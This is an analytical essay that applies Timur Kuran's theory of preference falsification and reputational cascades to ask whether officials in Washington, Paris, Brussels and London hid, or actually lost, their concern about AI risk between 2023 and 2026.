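From these cases Kuran concludes that a shift in private preferences can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. A shift in reputational payoffs can do both. News that many others secretly agree can also start one, but only where the payoffs and private views already allow it. Payoffs also have limits. In the last row, opponents of the government become much better at rewarding followers, yet only 5 per cent join because too few people already wanted change.

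Kuran's claim about private preferences depends on his starting point, where nobody is speaking out. In his examples, the penalty for speaking alone is heavy enough to silence even the keenest opponent, so nobody speaks first, however many keen opponents there are. If some people were already speaking, growing discontent could push their number past the tipping point without any change in the payoffs. Governments were never unanimous about the dangers of AI, so his result doesn't rule out a retreat that began among officials who had honestly stopped worrying.

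### The same arithmetic in reverse

Let 1 stand for voicing concern about AI and 0 for not voicing it, and keep the invented payoffs. Suppose many officials have private concern spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all of them are voicing it. Then a new boss arrives, or an important ally turns hostile, and the payoff from voicing concern drops by four points. Officials below 0.2 fall silent at once. With only 80 per cent still speaking, everyone below 0.4 now does better by keeping quiet. The share still speaking falls to 60 per cent, then 40, then 20, then zero, although no one's private concern has changed.

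The officials who cared least go quiet first. Those below 0.5 were exaggerating when they warned about AI, so they are being more honest when they stop. Only the officials above 0.5, most of whom go quiet later, are hiding their views. At the end all the officials are silent, and half of them are still worried. In this example, a researcher who found that the first officials to go quiet had never cared much might wrongly conclude that no one was under pressure. She would discover her mistake only by looking at the officials who held out longest.

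Thresholds alone can let a change in one government silence many others. Suppose ten governments are all voicing concern about AI risk, and each will continue only while at least k of the ten, including itself, do so. The value of k is 1 for the first government, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. The first government would speak even if it were alone, but it loses an election, and its successor says nothing about AI risk. Nine governments are still speaking, so the one that needs ten stops. That leaves eight, so the one that needs nine stops. The others stop one at a time in the same way, until only the government with k = 2 is left, and it stops too. These nine governments have gone quiet even though nobody in them has become less worried.

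Now suppose the three highest thresholds were all 8 instead of 8, 9 and 10. If the same government lost the same election, nine voices would remain, which is enough to meet every threshold, so no other government would go silent. Someone who judged private concern by counting silent governments would think it had vanished in the first case and held firm in the second, even though it was the same in both.

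The effect also depends on which government drops out. With the original thresholds, losing the government with k = 10 silences no others. Losing the one with k = 5 silences the five with higher thresholds and leaves four speaking. Losing the government prepared to speak alone silences all the rest.

Kuran also gives people different weights, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant far away. Suppose the government that changes hands carries three of the ten points, and the other nine participants share the remaining seven equally. Even if the three highest thresholds are 8, the total drops to 7 when the government goes silent, and everyone else follows.

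Recovery can be just as quick. In the first example, if the government with k = 1 starts speaking again, the one with k = 2 will join it, then the one with k = 3, and so on until all ten have resumed. But if the government with k = 4 speaks regardless while the one with k = 1 stays silent, only those with k = 2 and k = 3 will join it.

A temporary penalty could also silence officials and keep them silent after it ends, because each is waiting for the others to speak. Where Kuran finds stable equilibria at both 0 and 0.8, the payoffs are the same in each, and people stay at whichever one they have reached.

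### Revolutions that turn round

Kuran has written about how people hide their views after a revolution as well as before it. Iran's new rulers kept the universities closed for two years while professors redesigned their courses, and made criticism of Islam a crime under the constitution. They executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives demonstrating against the Shah, using force to prevent another cascade like the one that had brought hidden opinions into the open. Kuran thinks they did so partly because they remembered how fast the Shah's support had crumbled. They also had good reason to suspect that some of their own supporters had joined only because it had become the safe thing to do.

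In Turkey, the side with reason to hide its views has changed. Kuran described this history in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, when the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked him how one side comes to dominate a divided society. From the 1920s the state kept religion under tight control, and religious Turks resented it for decades. Early in this century Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power by appealing to them, and at first he won fair elections. Then his movement became repressive, which gave secular Turks reason to hide their views. Kuran said that religiosity had since fallen massively and that a movement to embrace secularism again was forming. "The pendulum can swing," he told Mounk. He gave no figures for the fall in religiosity, and the return to secularism was a prediction.

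Kuran's *Another Road to Serfdom* (2018) comes closest to describing a reverse cascade in a democracy. The essay, written in August 2017, is about an America divided between two intolerant coalitions: "identitarians", who organise around gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and "nativists", who distrust globalisation, immigration and cultural change. Kuran suggests that a large enough shock, such as two terrorist attacks on the scale of 11 September in quick succession, might let one coalition start crushing the other. Vocal defenders of religious freedom and due process "would start going quiet", and some people would turn on Muslims to advance their careers. Moderate journalists would radicalise themselves, perhaps from conviction but mostly out of fear.

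Mounk said Kuran had seen a possible cascade to the right after 2016, driven partly by a new right-wing political correctness that would make others hide their views. "That clearly hasn't happened," he told Kuran, who did not dispute this and went on to talk about Turkey. Kuran's essay had described what a shock might do, but also said that the stand-off between the two coalitions could last indefinitely. Because it allowed for both a cascade and a long stalemate, neither outcome could prove it wrong. Kuran wrote that social scientists can predict only the mechanisms likely to unfold under particular conditions. His work therefore describes how officials might have come to hide their worries about AI once Trump returned to office, but it doesn't show that they were bound to do so.

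### Losing a belief instead of hiding it

People also copy one another because they think others know something. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this an informational cascade. In their example, Ames says that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but defers to Ames, and Cotton is impressed that two people now believe it. By the time Entin hears, all his friends agree, so he assumes they can't all be wrong. Nobody is lying in this case, but in a reputational cascade Entin might say the dump was dangerous while thinking it perfectly safe, because he wanted to stay on good terms with his friends.

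Officials could stop talking about the dangers of AI because they are less worried or because they are hiding their concern. For example, an adviser in a small country may never have tested a frontier model and may rely on larger governments to tell her how dangerous these models are. When those governments stop issuing warnings, she may reasonably infer that their experts have seen something reassuring. She then drops the subject from her minister's speeches because she is less worried. A colleague who is as worried as ever writes an identical draft because the minister wants a trade deal.

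Kuran and Sunstein think informational and reputational cascades usually occur together and reinforce each other. As a view spreads, opposing voices drop out of public discussion, a process they call an "unavailability cascade". Someone who at first kept her doubts to herself hears fewer people express the same doubts, and may eventually stop having them. The "unthinkable ideas of one period", they write, can become "unthought" in the next. Officials who first hid their concern about AI might likewise lose it later. If such an official then told an interviewer that she wasn't worried, she would be telling the truth, but her answer would tell us little about what she thought when she went quiet.

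Most of their article is about panics over small risks, such as the alarm over buried chemicals at Love Canal, in New York State, and the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. They also mention the opposite problem, which matters more for AI. If the media neglect a real danger, they write, people may stay ignorant of it and not ask for action. In a footnote they add that the process that silences doubters can also dampen concern about dangers "that happen to be very serious", and so lead to deaths.

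A cascade needs people who respond at different times because they differ in what they know or how much they care about their standing. If everyone received the same news and reacted to it in the same way, Kuran and Sunstein point out, the result would be "a sudden collective shift by independent actors", not a cascade. For example, ten governments might each read the same economic forecast and start talking about growth the next day.

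### Which officials the model fits

Kuran's equations describe people who are numerous, individually unimportant and not publicly tied to a position. But he treats party leaders as "fully and unalterably committed" to their party's agenda, because nobody would believe a leader who reversed himself overnight. If the Shah had announced in 1978 that he now wanted to govern by fundamentalist Shi'i principles, the protesters in Tehran would not have believed him and would have stayed in the streets.

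Presidents and vice presidents belong with the leaders. Kuran and Sunstein note that a senior official's views put more pressure on others than a junior clerk's because the official has more favours to grant or withhold. We can use the model to describe how Vance's Paris speech, in which he dismissed hand-wringing about safety, might have changed the incentives of everyone listening, but not to determine whether he was sincere.

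Civil servants fit much better. There are many of them, few can change policy by speaking up, and their careers depend on people who notice what they say. Allied governments fit in some respects, since no one can order them to agree and they watch one another closely. But there are only a few dozen, and a British or French minister may well believe that what she says will affect the outcome. V doesn't include that reason to speak, so governments might hold out longer than the arithmetic suggests. Each of the ten governments in the example stands for whoever decides what it says.

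Kuran's assumption that everyone must choose a side fits diplomacy poorly, because a minister can leave AI risk out of a speech without denying that it exists. Most people would feel less guilty about doing that than about lying. Silence should therefore spread more readily than open denial, especially among ministers whose earlier warnings are on record. It would also be harder to interpret, because people leave things out of speeches for many reasons.

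### Orders, organisation and power

Critics of threshold models complain that they reduce politics to individuals watching one another. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) was written after the Arab Spring, when commentators were using these models to explain how social media had brought down governments. Slee argued that the models left out organisations, institutions and shared identity because these are hard to simulate, and that nobody had shown them to be unimportant.

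Kuran gave leaders a larger role than this suggests. In his account, they publicise hidden discontent so that people expect a larger opposition, persuade people to want change, and raise the rewards for joining. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations partly to convince the Shah's supporters that the Shah would soon fall. Later events in Iran still lend Slee some support. Shahir Shahidsaless, an Iranian-Canadian analyst writing for the Stimson Center in early 2026, accepts Kuran's account of 1979. He thinks that a majority of Iranians now want change and know that others do, yet repeated protests have failed. In his view, they lack a popular leader who could turn protest into lasting political action.

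This objection is weaker against a reverse cascade, because people can fall silent without organising. An official can stop warning about AI by leaving out a paragraph, while protesters have to keep gathering in the same place.

Power is a more serious problem, because a minister can tell her department to stop using the phrase "AI safety" and hundreds of people will comply by the end of the week. Many of them may be hiding what they think, but they are following an instruction, and none needed to see a colleague comply first. Slee quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that in politics "obedience and support are the same", and he doubts that the difference between them has much political meaning. He may be right while the instruction stands, but the difference matters once it is withdrawn, because officials who merely obeyed can resume what they were doing, and those who were persuaded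 won't want to.

Slee also disputes the idea that there is safety in numbers, pointing out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered in it. Similarly, Washington might ignore one small country that keeps warning about AI but retaliate against a bloc of twenty. If so, each government that fell silent would make it less dangerous for the others to speak, and the cascade would stop.

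His most damaging point is that, before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their discontent looks exactly like a nation of contented people, so anyone who diagnoses preference falsification does so afterwards. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, says that preference falsification made the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump hard to foresee, and all of them were over before anyone could apply the label. Silent officials pose the same difficulty, though they leave more traces than crowds do. They write memos, answer anonymous surveys, move budgets and talk to friends, and some of this becomes public.

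### Five tests

The cascade account has five testable implications. For each, it matters when the evidence was recorded, because people revise their memories. Kuran notes that after a revolution, many people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. He admires the historian Alexis de Tocqueville for relying almost entirely on documents from before 1789 in his book on the French Revolution. Similarly, an email an official sent in 2025 is better evidence of what she thought then than her claim in 2026 that she was worried all along.

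1. **The same people fell silent.** A person can hide a concern only if she has it. The clearest evidence would be an individual who warned about AI in 2023 or 2024, kept a similar job, and stopped. Where the quiet officials are all newcomers, the simplest explanation is that the old ones left.

2. **Costs rose first.** Officials should have had something to lose, such as a post, a budget or an ally's goodwill, before they went quiet. They may have acted on a threat they only expected. Kuran and Sunstein call this buying "reputational insurance", and give the example of an official who shades what she says about a waste spill in case public opinion later turns. But there has to be some sign that officials did expect it, or an imagined threat could explain any silence at all.

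3. **Private concern persisted.** This needs evidence from settings where nobody could hold an answer against the person giving it, from around the time she stopped speaking. If her private concern faded too, she changed her mind, perhaps in an informational cascade.

4. **Later movers responded to earlier ones.** Officials should have gone quiet at different times, and some should have done so because others had. A sequence of dates is not enough, since people can react to the same pressure at different speeds. If a hundred officials each gave way separately to one president, there would be a good deal of preference falsification and no cascade.

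5. **Concern returned when costs fell.** People who were only hiding a view should be able to voice it again quickly, without needing new evidence. If they speak up after an alarming discovery about AI, they may simply have learned something, and informational cascades are fragile in just this way because people in them know so little. Continued silence would count against the cascade account, though not decisively, because people who are waiting for one another can stay quiet after the danger has passed.

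## Did officials change their words, or did the officials change?

In some capitals but not others, the officials who went quiet in 2025 were the same people who had earlier warned about AI. In Washington, almost all the senior officials who had warned about it left. In Paris and Brussels, the same leaders stayed in office. In London, the ministers who put off an AI law belonged to the government that had promised it.

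### The Americans kept a promise

Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump said he would cancel it on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024).

The Republican Party then put the promise in its election platform, which a committee approved on 8 July 2024 and the party convention adopted a week later. In a two-sentence passage on AI, Republicans said they would repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The order was the only thing they called dangerous there. They said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Human flourishing was also one of the aims of the replacement order Trump signed six months later (Fortune, 2025).

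Trump may have taken this position for show. But Fortune (2024) reported that summer that AI was not yet a top concern for American voters, so he can't have expected it to win him many votes, though it may have pleased donors and allies. Whatever he privately thought, he had no earlier policy of his own to abandon when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and he had said for more than a year that he would revoke it.

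On one point, Vance's Paris speech drew on a suspicion of large companies that was older than his job as vice president. He argued that such companies ask for safety rules in order to shut out smaller rivals. In *Expert Comment*, a response to the summit from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green recalled that he had once tweeted that "it's time to break Google up" and had praised Lina Khan, a competition regulator known for taking on big technology firms. They doubted that the new administration would act on this suspicion, because Khan's successor was already retreating from her policies.

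The top American officials were therefore replaced, and preference falsification isn't needed to explain the change in language at that level. The cascade account could still apply to people who stayed. A new president brings in a few thousand political appointees, while most federal employees keep their jobs. Suppose a government scientist wrote in 2024 about models escaping human control and was still in her post the following spring. She would have known from Trump's review of work done under Biden's order that someone might soon review hers. If she dropped the subject, she would pass the first test.

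Even then, it would matter whether she was following her colleagues or a new director's instruction. The same test applies to members of Congress who had warned about AI and kept their seats. They are easier to study because they speak in public and have no director.

### France changed the summit before America changed presidents

Emmanuel Macron was president of France from the Bletchley summit through the Paris summit, and he had never been keen on AI rules. In June 2023 he told the audience at a large technology fair that "we're going to invest like crazy" in AI. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, contrasted him with the American AI leaders who were asking Washington to regulate the technology before it destroyed humanity. Their title goes further than the words they quote from him, which are about money and don't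 rule out that he was also worried about AI.

Macron was blunter by the end of the year. On 8 December 2023, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act. According to the European group DataEthics, Macron had wanted only voluntary rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Mistral, a French company less than a year old, made such models, and its main competitors in America and Britain faced no binding rules. Three days after the deal, Macron told an audience in Toulouse that the plans were "not a good idea" and that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) reported that he also complained that the British would escape the restrictions.

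France had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than six weeks before. The declaration left each country free to choose its own policy, so Macron wasn't contradicting himself. But his government was willing to sign a warning of catastrophe while resisting a law meant to prevent one. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how France, with Germany and Italy, tried to loosen the AI Act until the last minute, and voted for it only after pushing for amendments.

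The summit's label also changed. When Macron picked the engineer Anne Bouverot to organise it, a report in Modern Ghana still called it the next AI "safety summit". By the Seoul meeting on 21 May 2024, it was officially the AI Action Summit. French officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that safety would be one of five topics. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* noted that Macron had recently listed five areas in which France was fighting an AI "battle": talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Safety was not among them, and CSIS's researchers guessed that it might become part of governance.

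They were nearly right. The five themes in the final agenda were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The discussions from Bletchley and Seoul continued under "trust". Bouverot was already using the new name and asking for more than "commitments" in July 2024, when Haddad (2024) interviewed her for *Anne Bouverot, President Macron’s Special Envoy for AI, calls for action*. In a podcast interview that Neuillé quotes, she said a focus on safety tends to "sort of prevent people from being on the front foot". She added that after two summits people needed to know that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

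Bouverot was talking about what makes a good summit, and she didn't say that the dangers were small. But she gave her reason openly. People who hide a view under pressure usually prefer an excuse, and she could have stopped after giving a harmless one, that there is no point in meeting for the sake of meeting.

Trump's return can't have caused the name or the plan, since both date from the first half of 2024. The change in France's language about the dangers is harder to date. In May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit, France and China issued a joint declaration that covered AI safety and existential risks. Nine months later, the French hosts' summit statement contained no such warning. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford criticised the organisers at the time for this omission and for relegating the International AI Safety Report, which France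 had supported, to a side event.

Trump won his election during those nine months, and the French may have trimmed their language further because of it, but that would have been a small adjustment to a plan they already had. Macron is unlikely to have been hiding a fear of AI. He attacked the AI Act when many European politicians were celebrating it, and people who speak against the prevailing mood are more likely to mean what they say. This evidence is weaker because French businesses had long been asking him to criticize the Act. If he ever misstated his views, it could just as easily have been in November 2023, when he let France sign a warning that he may have thought exaggerated.

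### The same woman, seventeen months apart

Ursula von der Leyen is a much better comparison because she was president of the European Commission in both 2023 and 2025, and we have the full text of a major speech from each period.

In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) said that Europe should not underestimate the "very real threats" from AI, and read out the experts' statement on extinction that Sunak would quote six weeks later. She added that the technology was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly. She proposed a global framework with three pillars, the first of which was guardrails. She also wanted an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

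In Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen again began with the speed of progress, saying that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. In 2023 she had treated fast progress as a reason to hurry with the rules, but now she treated it as a reason to "accelerate Europe". *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* contains the word "race" four times and "risk" not at all, and she didn't mention extinction. She announced €50 billion of public money for AI, on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

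She did not disown her earlier position either. She also used the word "safety" four times in the speech, more warmly than Vance had. She told the audience that AI "has to be safe", defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, and argued that safety was good for business. Immediately afterwards, she promised to cut red tape.

Vance had spoken just before her and left without hearing her speech, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records. She could not have put together a €50 billion announcement in response to him in so little time, though she might have expected something like his speech and written hers to suit. But much of what she said about growth was already in her 2023 address. In that address, she announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for the report on competitiveness that he delivered a year later.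 She also promised to cut companies' reporting duties by a quarter and to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. The 2023 address included the warning alongside these plans, but she left it out in 2025.

Von der Leyen passes the first test, since she voiced an extreme concern, kept her job and stopped voicing it. But there is an innocent explanation. In September 2023 the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, and she used the speech to ask them to adopt it as soon as possible. Quoting a frightening sentence from hundreds of experts helped her case. By February 2025 the law had passed, and her audience in Paris was full of investors. A politician with the same private view might have given both speeches. We also can't be sure how much of the fear was hers, because she was quoting other people.

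### The British law that kept slipping

The change of government in July 2024 does not explain Britain's retreat, because Labour had promised more AI regulation than the Conservatives it replaced. In February 2024, the Conservatives said that "highly capable general-purpose AI" would probably need binding rules one day, but that introducing them too soon could stifle innovation, according to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

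Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said in the same month that his party would legally require AI companies to share their testing data. Labour's election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. If new officeholders alone explained the retreat, Britain should have had an AI law by 2025.

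The first signs of hesitation appeared in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. Ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN (2024) noted that this was not the explicit commitment to a bill that people had expected, and the law firm Linklaters observed that AI was missing from the list of bills announced that day. Trump was still a candidate, so this hesitation had some other cause. A new government with a large majority and a crowded programme may have had other priorities.

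Kyle, by now technology secretary, renewed the promise on 6 November 2024, the day after the American election. He told a Financial Times conference that Britain would legislate on the risks of AI within the next year, according to the newspaper's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was working and that the bill would make it legally binding. The bill would also turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. He told technology firms that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone adds an extra demand, and Computing reported that he meant to confine it to the most advanced models. He had been asking for a similar law since February.

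Kyle sounded different three months later, when he renamed the institute days after the Paris summit. He called the change a logical next step that would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, heard "a very similar note" to Vance's and thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump. Kyle also said that a government's main job was to keep its citizens safe, which Vance had not said, but the threat he described came from people who would use AI against the country. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

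Shortly after the summit, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeated the claim. A minister still spoke of legislation in July 2025, but Kyle's year ended in November without a bill. Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, had none either. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address. Breese (2026) contrasted this with its ambition to lead other countries on AI safety in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

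In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to dropping the idea when he told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that most of the companies building them were American or Chinese, so a law passed by Britain alone would have little effect and might restrict British access to their products. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) and Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported the interview.

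Reynolds, who had stood for election on the 2024 manifesto, objected to the risk of Britain acting alone. He did not claim that the models were safe. His objection is serious because Britain buys its best AI from abroad. But Britain was just as dependent on foreign companies in 2024, when his party made the promise, and Kyle presumably knew it. Either ministers later found that the companies, or the American government, were more willing to cut Britain off than they had thought, or they had always known the risk and became less willing to take it.

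If the anonymous sources were right, ministers had the motive that the cascade account requires. A minister who delays a bill to avoid annoying an ally may still think the bill is good. We should be careful with this evidence, because people who leak to newspapers often want to change the policy they are describing, and a complaint about giving in to Trump was a good way to embarrass a Labour government. The prime minister's office had denied that Washington influenced its decision on the Paris statement.

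Britain also had reasons of its own. Computing described an economy so weak that ministers were celebrating growth of 0.1 per cent, and AI was one of the few things that seemed to offer more. Tasioulas and his colleagues thought Britain refused to sign in Paris partly to align with the United States and partly because it had long preferred a less cautious approach than the European Union's. That preference goes back at least to 2022, when a Conservative government told existing regulators to regulate AI lightly.

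### Three people who can be compared with themselves

The British case depends on individuals, and Kyle is the most useful one to examine. He ran the technology department from July 2024 until September 2025, which covers the promise, the renaming and most of the delay. Between November 2024 and February 2025 his emphasis moved from binding companies to unleashing AI, and no election or change of job explains the shift. He never said that he had been wrong to want a law, and the government went on promising one. He talked less about the policy and failed to deliver it, but many ministers do this for reasons unrelated to fear.

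Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said in February 2025 that its "focus from the start has been on security". But the institute's founding paper listed bias and damage to democracy among its concerns, and Meyer found that the institute had invited applications for research grants on such subjects. Hogarth left out this part of the institute's history after that part had become unwelcome. We can't tell from this whether he had become less worried about AI, since security had always been a large share of the work and may have been the part he cared about.

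By contrast, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, publicly voiced concern about the delay, TechRepublic reported, even though her own party's ministers were responsible for it. She was not a minister, so she had less to lose than Kyle. One example can't settle much, but her criticism shows that any cascade did not silence everyone in Westminster.

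### Did the others follow Washington?

French officials had already settled on an "action" summit by May 2024, two months before the Republicans wrote their platform and almost six before the US election. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, Whitfield warned in *The AI Safety Summit process*, a post for the One World Trust, of "a real risk of AI safety being side-lined" while governments pursued economic growth.

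The cascade probably didn't begin in Paris. Macron does fit Kuran's model, in which the people who care least fall silent first. But Labour published its manifesto after the French had renamed the summit, and Kyle promised his law five months after that. If French officials had made it easier to stop worrying about AI in public, British officials didn't follow them quickly.

The Commission is in between. Von der Leyen was planning for growth in 2023, well before anyone could have been following Trump, but she dropped the warning at some point in the next seventeen months, and two speeches are too few to show when. By February 2025, Tasioulas and his colleagues saw a "Trump factor", in which tariff threats and the American refusal to join international efforts were nudging Europe towards lighter regulation. One of their examples, the withdrawn AI liability directive, was in trouble before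 Trump returned. They may be right that American pressure pushed Europe in that direction, but it may not have started the shift.

Only Britain changed course when the cascade account would predict, and the timing fits a government that was watching Washington. Kyle was still promising a law the day after the American election, when he had had little time to revise his remarks. By mid-February, less than four weeks after the inauguration, he was talking about growth, and soon his colleagues were telling reporters that the bill would wait.

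Britain's retreat from safety language is explained equally well by something simpler, a smaller ally adjusting to a larger one. A cascade would require a third government to have dropped the language because Britain had, and then perhaps a fourth because of the third. France can't be that third government, because it moved too early. Von der Leyen gave her Paris speech two or three days before Kyle renamed the institute, so she wasn't following him either.

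The table applies only the first test, so a pass means that someone in office said less than before, not that the person was still worried.

| Actor | Same person or party in office? | Earlier words | Later words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidency | No: Biden, then Trump | Biden, 2023: developers must report on their most powerful models | Trump, 2025: sustain American dominance in AI | Fails. Voters replaced the people who had warned |
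| US career staff | Mostly yes | Work on safety under Biden's order | Varies by person | Open. Needs evidence about named individuals |
| France | Yes: Macron | 2023: signs the Bletchley warning but calls the AI Act "not a good idea" | 2025: hosts a summit on action and investment | Weak pass. Fewer warnings, but the turn began before Trump's return |
| European Commission | Yes: von der Leyen | 2023: quotes the warning of extinction | 2025: AI "has to be safe", with no mention of extinction | Pass. The clearest change by one person |
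| British government | Yes, from July 2024: Labour, with Kyle as technology secretary until September 2025 | 2024: binding rules within a year | 2025: "unleash AI", with the bill delayed | Pass. The only change that closely followed Trump's return |

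## Did voicing concern about AI safety become costly?

Ursula von der Leyen and Peter Kyle were both still in office in early 2025, and both said less about the dangers of AI than they had before. If either was hiding a fear, voicing it must have become risky for them, and they must have known or suspected this before they began saying less.

A loss gives people a reason to hide what they think only if they can avoid it by watching what they say. Suppose a new mayor closes a city's flood office because she would rather spend the money on roads. The engineers lose their jobs whatever they have said about floods. If she instead keeps the office open but never promotes anyone who mentions floods in a meeting, the engineers can protect themselves by avoiding the subject, and some of them will. An explanation based on preference falsification requires a penalty for speaking, as in the second case,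 and not just a change in priorities.

### A radioactive word

Part of the stigma around the term "AI safety" in Washington predated Trump's second term. Kara Frederick, who had run the technology policy centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in 2024 that the term was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes her and notes that she later became a special assistant to Trump. She objected to the phrase, not to guardrails, and said she didn't think "the Wild West" had worked out in other areas of technology. A conservative who wanted the government to test AI models therefore had a good reason to avoid the term when asking for it.

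Axios (2025) reported that members of Congress had backed a bipartisan bill to rename the US AI Safety Institute, and that in early February 2025 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte said he would reintroduce the idea. He wanted to call the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

### Pressure on the safety institute's staff

Two of the institute's senior people left around the time Trump took office. Rob Reich, one of its first employees, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that he stayed until 17 January 2025, shortly before the new administration arrived. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February (Insurance Journal, 2025). She had helped to write Biden's AI order (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*). People with close ties to one president often leave when the next one takes over.

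On 7 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled the institute's trip to the Paris summit. The administration had also cancelled trips by other Commerce Department and Homeland Security officials, so the decision may have had little to do with AI safety. It kept the institute's experts from speaking in Paris, but it doesn't show that anyone was punishing them for earlier statements.

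The threat to their jobs was more serious. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the safety institute's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees. These were mostly recent hires with weak job protection, and most of the safety institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. For twelve days, they had reason to expect dismissal. Axios (2025) then reported that NIST had dismissed 73 people on 3 March, of whom 42 worked in its semiconductor offices and none were technical staff.

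A threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. But this threat applied to recent hires across the federal government, and Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute's subject or just whoever was easiest to fire. If it was just firing whoever was easiest to fire, a scientist could not have saved her job by avoiding the word "safety", any more than the engineers in the closed flood office could have saved theirs.

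Many of those who objected in public were outside the government. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would do nothing for American competitiveness. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, also criticised the cuts under his own name. Another former Commerce official, who would speak only anonymously, warned that being "allergic" to the word safety would leave the government knowing less about the most powerful models.

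The offices of the four senators who had led a bipartisan effort on AI policy all declined to comment. Two of the senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, were Republicans who might have feared annoying Trump. The other two, Martin Heinrich and Chuck Schumer, were Democrats with much less to fear from him. Because the Democrats' offices also declined, the Republicans' silence is poor evidence of fear.

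### The instruction to research partners

In early March, NIST told scientists who worked with the safety institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The instruction came in a new version of the research agreement for the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other groups that helped develop its methods. The previous version had encouraged members to look for models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

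This is much closer to the second mayor's policy, because a partner could comply by changing its words. It also came six weeks after Trump's January order, so the pressure began before the partners changed their language. But "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" usually refer to social harms such as discrimination, which the order had singled out. Officials may have removed "AI safety" too because they associated it with the same politics. Either way, a researcher worried about losing control of a model had to describe her work differently.

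The instruction also came from above, so no partner needed to see another comply first. A partner that refused probably risked losing little more than its membership, since its scientists could still write about safety in their own papers. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it was hard to find out what the consortium had done since 2024. In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and asked members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The new working groups cover testing, "risks and impacts", bias, and chemical and biological security, so they keep most of the old subjects.

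The contrast between the research the administration would fund and the language it would accept was clearest in September 2025. In the speech in which he rejected global governance of AI, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk" were dangers to progress. Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* noted that in the same week he and the budget director, Russell Vought, told federal agencies to invest in research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems". A scientist who read both statements could have concluded that she should apply for money to make AI controllable but say little about the dangers of uncontrolled AI.

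Officials could want controllable AI for ordinary reasons, such as an army's need for drones that follow orders. Still, the funding is better evidence that voicing concern about AI safety became risky than the threatened dismissals are. Kratsios would have had no reason to fund the work if the administration had only lost interest in it.

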